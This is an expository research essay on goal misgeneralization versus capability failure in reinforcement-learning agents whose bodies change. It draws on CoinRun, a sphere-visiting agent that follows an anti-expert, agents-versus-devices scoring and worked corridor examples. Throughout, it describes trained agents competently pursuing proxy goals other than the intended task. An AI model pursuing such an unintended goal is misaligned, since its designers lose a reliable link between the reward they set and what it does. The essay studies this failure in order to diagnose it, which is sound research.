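# Embodiment Shifts as a Test of Goal Misgeneralization and Capability Failure

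## Bodies, goals and two ways to fail

An embodiment shift is a change in an agent's body, actuators or sensors between training and use, while the intended task stays the same. For example, a motor may wear out, or a workshop may fit a longer forearm. The agent, usually a robot or a simulated one, tends to do worse afterwards. This may be a capability failure, in which the agent loses its skill and achieves nothing in particular, or goal misgeneralization, in which it keeps its skill but applies it to something other than the task.

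The terms "goal misgeneralization" and "capability failure" come from research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The standard demonstrations are simple games in which the agent's body never changes. Many robotics studies do change the body, but they mostly measure how often the robot succeeds and seldom record what it does instead when it fails. No published experiment seems to have changed only the body and then recorded which goal the agent pursued.

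### A robot arm as a decision problem

A robot arm bolted to a table must lift a cup within its reach, using a two-finger gripper and an overhead camera. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the angle and speed of every joint and the position of the cup. The arm's computer receives only *observations*, the camera images and joint-sensor readings, which leave out parts of the state such as the cup's weight. An *action* is a command that the computer sends to the motors, which it does many times a second. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, such as where the elbow will be a moment from now given its current angle and the voltage on its motor. The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to what happens, say 1 when the cup is ten centimetres off the table and 0 otherwise. The *policy*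 is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Training runs the policy repeatedly and adjusts its *weights*, the numbers inside its neural network, so that it collects more reward.

Engineers often stop updating a policy's weights after training. If the policy also cannot infer from recent experience that its body has changed, it is a *frozen policy*. It typically runs without a reward signal, so its weights and observations determine whatever it aims at.

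In *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto usually treat a robot arm's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware as part of the environment rather than the agent. The chapter on finite Markov decision processes gives the voltages applied to an arm's motors as an example of actions. Under this convention, an arm with a new forearm is formally the same agent in a different environment.

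This is only a convention, but it makes it easy to say what changes with the body. He and Xu (2026) write a robot's environment as $E = (\mathcal{O}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, \Omega, R)$ in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works on reusing robot experience. The first three symbols are the sets of possible observations, states and actions. $P$ is the dynamics, $\Omega$ is the observation model (which observation a given state produces) and $R$ is the task specification, which for the arm is the reward. The body affects every symbol except, ideally, $R$.

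### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization involves no robot and no change of body. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates so many levels that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing them. The character starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward, 10 points, and ends the level. The researchers changed the game so that the coin was always at the far right of the training levels, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps of training on 100,000 such levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. They then put the coin at random reachable spots and tested the agent zero-shot, which means without further training.

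The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way. The reward function was sound, since it rewarded only getting the coin. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the case to distinguish a wrong goal that comes from badly specified feedback from one that a system learns despite sound feedback. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score on every level. A goal like "go right", which coincides with the intended goal in training but can differ from it later, is a *proxy goal*.

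Langosco and colleagues tested how persistent the proxy was by training a series of agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted a capability failure when the character died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and measured this on levels of the ordinary training kind. They counted goal misgeneralization when the character missed the coin but still reached the end, and measured this on levels with displaced coins. Random placement in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. Because the two counts come from different levels, they do not divide up a single pool of failures. Anyone adapting the design to test a changed body would want both counts from the same runs.

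The missed-coin count has to be compared with a baseline, because an agent with no interest in coins will still hit one occasionally when it lies on the agent's path. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Even the agent that had never met a displaced coin in training missed fewer than that. So "go right" describes its behaviour well but not completely, because it kept some tendency to move towards the coin.

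The goal "go to the wall" would also fit the behaviour, but a further test gave evidence against it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right on all 114 occasions when it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the trained network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. One training run had produced different proxies in two parts of the same system. The short summary, that the agent goes to where the coin used to be, is therefore slightly oversimplified.

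*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why so few levels can make such a difference. The total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if the best way to pursue the proxy does badly by the true goal, and α is the share of such levels in training. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is still optimal on all the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. If training can end with any policy within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, then it can end with a policy that pursues only the proxy. This argument proves that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the paper's maze experiments, with a mouse and a cheese that usually lay in one corner, training on a fixed mixture of levels did produce corner-seeking mice. Methods that kept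 selecting the levels where the policy fell furthest short of the best achievable score did better, though not in every case.

### Losing the skill, or keeping it for something else

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, put the two failures informally. In a capability failure the policy acts incompetently in the new conditions. In goal misgeneralization its behaviour competently advances some high-level goal, only not the intended one. (Formal definitions exist, and they have to say what "competently" and "goal" amount to.)

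*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training it was accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view alone but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent competently followed the anti-expert and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included its past reward. Inverting the view resembles an embodiment shift, since a robot whose camera was mounted upside down would have the same view. In this one case, that change caused the capability failure, while replacing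 the expert led the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

The same experiment shows why many researchers worry more about wrong goals than about incompetence. Following the anti-expert led to a heavily negative score, while doing nothing or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states.

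For robots, I would not assume that capability failures are less dangerous than goal misgeneralization. A heavy arm that has lost control of its elbow can break someone's hand, while an arm that neatly puts the cup on the wrong shelf harms nobody.

 The argument concerns the worst that could happen, and that grows with the agent's competence and reach.

The two failures also need different repairs. Ngo and colleagues imagine a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what its actions will do and one that evaluates the results. Improving the first model should reduce capability failures. But if the second is biased, the same improvement makes matters worse, because the policy pursues the wrong goal more competently. An engineer who restores a damaged robot's dexterity without checking its goal runs this risk.

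### What counts as a change of body

He and Xu distinguish an embodiment gap, where the body, sensors or action interface changes, from a task gap, where the reward, goal or demonstrations change. Different embodiment changes affect different parts of the decision problem, but all of them leave the intended task the same.

| Change | Example on the arm | Part of the decision problem that changes |
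|---|---|---|
| Locked, weak, reversed or delayed actuators | The elbow moves half as far as the command asks | Dynamics; with a delay, the state must also include commands still on their way |
| Limb length and mass | A longer forearm | Dynamics, including where the hand ends up for given joint angles |
| Number and arrangement of limbs | A second arm, or a hand with three fingers | The sets of states and actions, the dynamics, and usually the observations |
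| Sensors and camera mounting | The overhead camera moves to the wrist | Observation model, and sometimes the set of observations |
| The robot's appearance in its own images | A repainted arm | Observation model, through the images alone |

Changing the number of limbs is especially awkward to test because the old policy may have outputs for motors that no longer exist. Someone then has to build an adapter before testing can start, and a failure may come from the adapter. Even a modest change of body can require new behaviour for the same goal, so a change in how a robot moves does not by itself show that its goal has changed. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "lift the cup", which may require a different grasp when the number of fingers changes.

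Domae and colleagues set aside changes of scene, such as new lighting or new-looking objects in front of the same robot, and changes of task, in which the same robot follows a new procedure. CoinRun is a change of scene by this standard, since the coin moved but the character's body stayed the same. The benchmark *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), which alters things while a robot policy is performing a task, makes similar distinctions. It has perceptual changes such as a lighting switch, physical changes such as moving the target, embodiment changes, and a change of intent that revises the instruction. Its embodiment changes are a push on the arm and a block slipping from the gripper. Both happen once and leave the arm's body unchanged, so we learn little from them about how a policy behaves in a new body.

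The borders are not sharp. *CALVIN-MAX* classifies a camera shift as a perception change, while He and Xu count sensors as part of embodiment. Loads are even harder to classify. A cup full of lead is plainly an object in the scene, but once the gripper closes on it, the arm behaves like a weaker arm. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts whatever the robot is carrying as part of its body, together with the actuators and the controller, because all of these help turn commands into motion.

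### Why only skill should suffer, and why that may be wrong

A new body changes the dynamics or the observations but not the reward, unless the reward refers to the body itself. A simple expectation, then, is that the agent will keep aiming at the cup but be worse at getting it.

Zhang and colleagues supply good evidence for this view. They took five frozen policies that work from camera images and written instructions, and tested them on simulated household tasks under eleven hidden physical changes, including weakened joints, delayed commands, a motor response cut to 30% and a 35-newton load that appears when the robot grasps an object. Average success was 27.8%. They then corrected only the commands, leaving each policy and its plans unchanged. After each short burst of movement, their method compares the actual motion with the motion the original robot would have made, estimates how the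 body now responds, and adjusts the next commands. If the arm moves half as far as it should, the method roughly doubles the commands. Average success rose to 62.9%. In the recovered episodes, the plan must already have been good enough, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it usually is.

More than a third of the episodes still failed, some of them because a motor at half strength can need commands beyond the range the robot accepts. On the simplest shifts, even a version that knew the true change in advance succeeded only 82.9% of the time. But a success rate cannot show whether the robot was pursuing the wrong goal in any of the remaining failures.

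One reason to doubt the simple expectation is that training shapes a policy through observations that all came through the old body, rather than installing the reward in it as a goal. Suppose the cup always stood at about the same distance during training, so the elbow was nearly straight whenever the fingers closed on the cup. "Bring the fingers to the cup" and "straighten the elbow, then close the fingers" would have earned the same reward every time. With a longer forearm, a policy with the elbow goal will reach smoothly past the cup and close its fingers on air.

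*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' notation, α is zero. If every training episode uses the same forearm and the same cup distance, no episode penalizes the elbow goal, however long training continues.

Evidence from games gives only a rough guide to whether real policies pick up goals of this kind. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. The choices were surprisingly orderly, and a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended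 to influence choices more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in another maze, with colour mattering more than shape. Their agent had learned to fetch a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. So agents in new conditions often pursue something coherent, but it is hard to predict which feature they will pursue.

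A robot's body offers many candidates. A policy has no reason to represent the length of the forearm, which never varies in training, but the angle of the elbow varies constantly and may predict reward very well. According to He and Xu, policies trained on data from several robots can also learn shortcuts that identify the source of the data. The arm's appearance is an obvious clue to which robot the data came from.

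The shifts in *RoboAda* could not have exposed an elbow goal. A weak motor, a delay or a hidden load doesn't change the lengths of the limbs or the position of the camera, so a straight elbow still puts the fingers at the cup. With corrected commands, the robot succeeds whichever of the two goals it has. To distinguish the two goals, an experimenter has to change the geometry of the arm or what the robot sees of itself.

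## Telling a wrong goal from a lost capability when the body changes

Suppose a robot arm trained to reach for a cup is given a longer forearm and misses. Its policy may have learned the wrong goal, such as straightening the elbow. It may instead be aiming for the cup but planning for the old forearm, or it may just be replaying a memorized movement. To choose between these explanations, an observer first needs a rule for when a movement counts as pursuing a goal.

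### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes such a rule. An observer can treat a system as a *device*, which is a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which picks its outputs because they serve some goal. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because the goal "reach the ground" doesn't explain its curved path. A neural network that plays strong Go without searching ahead is easier to predict as an agent. It is also a fixed mapping, but the goal "win the game" is far shorter to state than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

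Langosco and colleagues build their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did in the new conditions. They compute how probable τ is under each kind of description:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

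The agent mixture is on the left. Each term is the probability that an agent with goal R (written as a reward function) would produce trajectory τ, multiplied by η, the observer's prior probability for that goal. The device mixture on the right does the same for goalless rules d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new conditions is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories. If the observer initially considers the two descriptions equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$. The same calculation ranks the goals by giving more weight to those that predict the trajectory well.

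The observer also has to decide how well an agent would pursue its goal. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition by scoring four kinds of trajectory in a 20-by-20 gridworld. In this gridworld, an agent takes the shortest path to a target square, which can be any accessible square, but errs at an unknown rate. A device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it.

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
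|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy: shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean better predictions. The definition sorts all four cases correctly, though the odds for classifying the capability failure as a device are only about 14 to 1, because neither description predicts random steps well. These were easy cases, since the researchers scripted the trajectories as clear examples of each type and used no trained network.

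A robot with a damaged body may fail in a more orderly way, such as driving in circles because of a weak wheel. Orseau and colleagues scored a system that ran in circles for 25 steps, and the device description received a probability of essentially 1, since a few reactions of the form "after moving up, move left" predict the whole path. A system that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device, although its behavior could look like a goal of avoiding walls. So regular movement doesn't show a goal if a short reactive rule predicts it just as well.

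The definition is hard to apply to anything as complicated as a robot arm. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is difficult to write down and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. Even for CoinRun, they counted outcomes instead of computing the mixtures.

### Whether the intended task is still possible

Suppose a fault leaves an arm able to swing only to the left, and the cup is on the right. The arm swings smoothly to its leftmost position and stays there. Its reward is low and "go left" predicts its movement well, so from the comparison we may well conclude that it has the wrong goal, even though no policy could have reached the cup with that body.

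Shah and colleagues close this gap by adding the condition that the model must still have, in the new setting, the capabilities the intended goal requires. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal but not the intended one. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there, perhaps with a little further training, is quick compared with training a new model from scratch. A goal fits the behaviour if the untuned model already does the corresponding task well, even if the model has no internal representation of the goal.

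The left-swinging arm fails the capability test, so this is a capability failure even if the movement looks purposeful. A policy also fails the test if it has lost the skill, even though its body could still do the job. Engineers will want to distinguish this from a body that can no longer do the job, because only a lost skill can be fixed in software.

Tuning a policy with a reward after the body changes can teach it a new goal along with the new skill. Suppose an arm with the straight-elbow goal is trained for an hour with its longer forearm and then lifts the cup. This shows that the original policy was capable of the task in Shah and colleagues' sense. But the training may also have replaced the elbow goal, so the tuned policy is no longer good evidence of the original policy's goal. Identifying that goal requires testing the untuned weights.

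"Quickly" is also vague. If an elbow motor runs backwards, changing one sign in the controller fully restores the arm, but a hand with an extra finger may need new outputs and weeks of training. Somewhere between these cases the policy is no longer capable of the task, and the provisional test has no cutoff for this.

### A corridor with reversed motors

A case simple enough to work out by hand shows how much the verdict can depend on the observer's priors. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven cells. In training, the reward was always at the right-hand end, and the robot learned to press "right". Then someone reverses its motors. The robot presses "right" five times and arrives at the left-hand end, where there is no reward. It meets the capability condition because it could have reached the reward by pressing "left", and brief tuning would teach it to.

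Suppose the observer considers the two ends equally likely as goals and assumes that an agent moves towards its goal with probability 0.9 at each step. An agent that wants the left end would produce this walk with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$, and one that wants the right end with probability $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. The agent mixture is the average of the two, about 0.295. If the only device under consideration moves at random, the device mixture is $0.5^5 \approx 0.031$. The walk is more than nine times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture, and the left end is the goal that fits, so the verdict is "wrong goal".

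An observer who knows how the robot was trained would surely also consider a device that always presses "right", which would produce the walk with probability 1. If this device receives half of the device prior, the device mixture becomes $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.031 \approx 0.516$, which is larger than 0.295. The verdict changes to "lost capability", meaning that the robot is repeating a habit that no longer works, even though its behavior is the same in both calculations.

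Orseau and colleagues avoid picking such numbers by hand. Their basic formulas average over every possible error rate for the agent and every possible strength of habit for the device. In the corridor, if every cell looks the same to the device, each formula gives the average of $x^5$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, which is 1/6, so the agent and the device tie exactly.

| What the observer assumes | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
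|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are right 90% of the time; devices move at random | 0.295 | 0.031 | 0.90 |
| The same agents; half the device prior on "always press right" | 0.295 | 0.516 | 0.36 |
| All error rates and all strengths of habit equally likely | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.50 |

Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. They present the probability as subjective, a measure of how useful it is for a particular observer to call the system an agent. In one of their examples, a system heads for one target, then turns round and goes to another. Describing the system as a device explains this path better if the observer considers only agents with a single fixed goal, but describing it as an agent explains the path much better once the observer also allows agents that occasionally switch goals.

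Collecting longer trajectories does not always help either. If the observer considers every possible computer program as a device, the programs include ones that imitate agents. Any agent then has a description as a device at a fixed extra cost, so the advantage of the agent description can never grow beyond that cost, however long the observer watches. (A prior that also penalizes slow programs weakens this result.)

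All three corridor calculations assume that an agent knows which way its motors will move it, which may well be false after its body changes.

### Ants on stilts

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander in search of food and then walk straight home. They get their direction from the sky, and in 2006 biologists tested whether they get the distance from their steps. The biologists trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder, caught them there and altered their legs. Some ants got stilts made of pig bristles, and others had their legs cut down to stumps. The biologists then gave each ant a piece of food and released it in a parallel channel to walk home.

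An ant normally walks straight until it has covered the distance it expects, then makes a U-turn and paces back and forth looking for the nest entrance. In groups of 25, the median distance from the start to the point where ants searched was 10.20 metres for unaltered ants, 15.30 metres for ants on stilts and 5.75 metres for ants on stumps. These distances fit the idea that each ant took about as many steps home as it had taken on the way out, when its legs were still normal.

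Stride length explains the direction of these errors better than their size. In separate films, ants on stumps took strides a third shorter than normal, which roughly accounts for how early they stopped. Ants on stilts took strides only 14% longer than normal, enough for an overshoot of about 1.5 metres, but they overshot by about five. The biologists got a prediction close to the observed distance by assuming that the ants walked faster and so took longer strides, but most of the ants on stilts did not walk that fast.

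The route alone doesn't show whether an ant on stilts was aiming for the nest or for a place five metres beyond it, but a second test rules out the more distant goal. The biologists returned the ants to the nest and waited for them to come back to the feeder, so that this time they had walked out on their altered legs. On the way home, ants on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and ants on stumps at 10.25. An ant aiming for a spot 15 metres away should have kept going to it. The ants need not have learned anything about their legs in the meantime, since an error in stride length cancels out when it affects the outward and homeward trips equally.

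This is *miscalibration*, in which the agent keeps its goal but holds a false belief about what its body does. For an ant, "belief" means just whatever inside it converts steps into distance. The ants could still walk, and filming showed that their leg coordination was almost unaffected. They were also still looking for the nest, but they misjudged how far they had walked.

Ngo and colleagues imagine a policy with a transition model, which predicts what actions will do, and a reward model. In a miscalibrated agent, the transition model is wrong about the body, while the reward model is sound. Miscalibration is therefore a capability failure by its cause, but it can look like goal misgeneralization because the behaviour it produces can be efficient and well directed. It should be diagnosed separately because the repair is different. The agent needs correct information about its body, and retraining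 its goal would at best waste effort. The command correction of Zhang and colleagues is such a repair, since it made what each policy had learned about its body roughly true again.

Miscalibration also exposes a weakness in the formal definition. The observer of the corridor robot could consider four agents instead of two, by pairing each goal with a belief that the motors are normal or reversed. Orseau and colleagues' framework allows this because an agent's model of its environment may be imperfect. If each agent has a quarter of the prior, the agent mixture is still about 0.295. But two agents now explain the walk equally well, one that wants the left end and knows its motors are reversed, and one that wants the right end and believes they are normal.

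The formal definition of Langosco and colleagues requires only that reward be low and that the behavior be better described as an agent's than as a device's. It would count the second agent as a case of goal misgeneralization, even though that agent has exactly the goal its designers intended. Their informal description, in which the agent appears to optimize a different reward, would exclude it. An observer who applies the formal definition after a change of body should therefore also check which combinations of goals and beliefs about the body fit the behavior.

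The formal definition scores only trajectories from the new conditions, but behavior in the old body is also useful evidence. With normal motors, the corridor robot walked five steps to the right. An agent that knows its motors in both cases and has one fixed goal must have chosen wrongly at every step of one of the two walks. The probability of both walks together is $0.9^5 \times 0.1^5$, or about 0.000006, compared with $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ for a device that moves at random. So the idea that the robot wanted the left end all along fits the new walk well but explains the two walks together far worse than random movement does. The remaining explanations are that the robot has a habit of pressing "right", or that it wants to reach the right end but has a false belief about its motors.

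### Would the system act differently if it knew?

One way to separate a habit from a false belief is to correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on this idea, proposing that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

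Kenton and colleagues criticize the comparison of agents and devices because it considers only what a system actually does, and so might count the rock as an agent. They also point out that when a system has very few possible behaviours, each can be described so briefly that mentioning a goal cannot shorten the description. The corridor robot is close to this case, since "always press right" is about as short as a description can be.

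Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability $p = 0.75$ it moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

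$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left would succeed only 30% of the time. If the ice worsens until $p = 0.25$, choosing right succeeds with probability $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$, and choosing left with probability 0.70. A mouse that knows about the new ice switches to left because its goal is still the same. Reversed motors are the extreme case, with $p = 0$.

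The switch shows that the mouse is pursuing something, but not that it is pursuing cheese. A mouse that simply liked the right-hand square would switch too. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues propose making the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that knows this and wants only cheese then has no reason to adjust to the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square still does. A change of body can therefore help to identify a goal, provided that the experimenter can also control what each outcome leads to.

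Telling a wrong goal from a lost capability depends on whether the mouse knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agent settles on a policy, which it can take into account, from interventions made afterwards without its knowledge. If the ice changes for good and the mouse has many trials on it, the mouse can learn about the change and adapt, so the change is *informed*. A change is *uninformed* if it lasts for a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, because the mouse cannot adapt to it. The biologists made an uninformed change when they altered the ants' legs at the feeder.

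If an agent has no information that its body has changed, its failure to adapt is no evidence about its goal. A frozen policy never has this information. An adaptive policy may start without it but infer the change after a few seconds of movement, so its later behaviour is better evidence of its goal than its first reaction.

Kenton and colleagues go further and conclude that frozen policies are generally not agents. Their example is a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because it never adapts, the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning process would have produced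 a different policy if the robot's actions had had different effects in training. The process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not, because it would keep acting the same way if those effects changed.

This conflicts with the agents-and-devices account, under which a frozen Go network is a clear example of an agent. Orseau and colleagues measure whether mentioning a goal helps to predict what a system does, while Kenton and colleagues are concerned with whether the system's behaviour depends on its consequences. Both are reasonable uses of the word "agent", but they lead to different experiments. On the adaptation account, one finds out what a reinforcement-learning system pursues by changing the robot's body and retraining the policy. That shows what the training process selects for, but not where the existing weights will take an altered robot, which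 is what its owner needs to know. The comparison of agents and devices is more useful for that, although it depends on priors.

The adaptation test can also give the wrong result when a robot is incompetent. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents and goals in a system, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change they know about. A robot with plenty of experience in its new body may still be unable to work out how to use it. It would then fail to adapt, and the procedure could miss the robot's goal. So a lost capability can look like having no goal, much as miscalibration can look like having the wrong one.

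### The argument that behaviour cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that however long observers watch an agent, they cannot separate its goals from its skill without assuming something about one of them. They write about humans, but most of the argument applies to any policy. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's abilities, mistakes and biases.

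1. At best, an observer knows the complete policy π, meaning what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.
2. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So behaviour alone does not rule out any goal.
3. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Here the simplest explanation is the one that the shortest computer program can generate.
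4. Any explanation yields the policy as soon as one applies the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some empty explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. One is that the agent wants nothing and just does π. Another is that it wants only to do, at each moment, whatever π does at that moment.
5. Take the true explanation and reverse both halves, so that the agent wants the opposite and acts against its own wishes. The behaviour is identical, and the explanation is only slightly longer.
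6. A sensible account of a human being has to specify where and how badly that person goes wrong, so it is probably more complex than the empty explanations.

If this is right, an observer who uses Occam's razor may choose an empty explanation over a sensible one, and cannot tell a goal from its opposite. The first five steps rest on definitions and proofs, with a proviso about programming languages. The sixth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. It may not hold for a robot whose mistakes are few and simple, but even then the fifth step is enough to leave the observer unable to tell opposite goals apart.

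In the corridor, reversed motors make a robot that seeks the right end behave like one that seeks the left end. The averaging formula that Orseau and colleagues use can't distinguish these two goals, because it covers every error rate from 0 to 1 and so includes an agent that wants the right end but chooses wrongly at almost every step. With only two directions, both goals explain the leftward walk equally well, and each scores 1/6. The problem is smaller on a grid with four directions, because an agent that is always wrong usually has several wrong moves to choose from, and the formula spreads the probability over them.

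The argument also implies a limit on what researchers can learn by trying more bodies. If an agent always acts optimally, observing it under enough different dynamics narrows down its goal, so researchers hope to infer a reward from its behaviour in several bodies. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the agent may be bad at pursuing its goal in some unknown and systematic way, the ambiguity between goal and competence can remain across any number of environments.

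One reply that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that in some languages the true explanation is the shortest. They concede this, and limit their claim to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing both halves of an explanation, take little code. What counts as a reasonable language is an open question. But a language that favours the true explanation only because someone designed it to do so already contains the answer, so it doesn't help an observer who is still looking for it. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either, because the empty explanations still count as simple under measures that include running time.

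A better reply is that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions include a view of what counts as roughly rational behavior, and they hope a few simple ones will be enough. The gridworld test already relies on some. It allows only squares as goals, which excludes "do whatever π does", and it assumes that agents seek short paths but sometimes slip. With those restrictions, it gives sensible answers.

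Engineers are in a stronger position than someone watching a stranger, because they know the reward they used in training and exactly what they changed in the body. If the policy is frozen, they also know that its weights are the same before and after the change, so one explanation has to account for its behavior in both bodies. They still need assumptions, because a perverse robot with the opposite goal would have behaved identically in training. They can exclude that robot with the mild assumption that a policy which reliably earned its reward was not trying to avoid it.

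The last reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are excellent, but Bob's confidence suggests that his are better. Alice calls, either because she wants to win the money or because she wants to lose to Bob to flatter him. In this hand, those goals are opposites. If she wants to win, her program could estimate her chance of winning from her cards and call if it is high. If she wants to lose, it could estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is low. Anyone who reads the two programs can see which goal each one serves, but only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

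A neural network's internal signals are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what they represent. This is much easier with a robot than with a person, because researchers can record every internal signal, run the same policy repeatedly and change one signal at a time to see what happens. In the corridor robot, they might look for a signal that predicts the next cell. If the policy predicts a cell to the right each time the robot rolls left, it is miscalibrated. If it makes no prediction and nothing inside it tracks either end of the corridor, "always press right" is the better description.

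## Carrying a learned reward to a new body

Sometimes the goal exists separately as a reward function, so nobody has to look for it inside a network. An engineer can copy that function to a robot with a different body and train a new policy there. The new policy learns from scratch, so it doesn't inherit the old body's habits. Whether the goal carries over depends on what the reward refers to and, if an algorithm learned the reward from behaviour, on how much the reward reflects the old body.

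### What counts as the same goal

A reward of 1 whenever the cup is on the shelf depends only on the cup and the shelf, so it applies unchanged to a longer arm or a robot on wheels. Rewards for walking usually depend on the body, for example on the forward speed of the torso. A four-legged robot that loses a leg keeps its torso, so the same reward applies. A snake-like robot has no torso, so someone has to choose which segment's speed counts. Transferring the reward to such a body requires a *correspondence*, a rule $c$ that matches each state $s$ of the new body with a state of the old one, so that $R_{\text{new}}(s) = R_{\text{old}}(c(s))$. The choice of $c$ is part of the goal, and the old robot's behaviour can't determine it.

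If a reward penalizes motor effort, moving it to a new body can reverse the best behaviour even though the formula stays the same. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step for moving forward and loses 0.1 for each motor it runs. With eight motors, it gains 0.2 per step by walking. A six-legged version with twelve motors would lose 0.2 per step, so its best policy is to stand still. That robot has lost no skill and follows its reward exactly, but its designers would hardly call this the same goal. A weak motor causes a similar problem, because if it needs commands twice as large for the same motion, and the penalty grows with the square of the command, the penalty for that motion quadruples.

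A learned reward can need a correspondence between the old body and the new one even when the goal concerns only the world outside the robot. Its input is whatever the old robot's sensors recorded. If that includes joint angles, the algorithm may represent "the cup is on the shelf" by the angles at which the old arm put it there.

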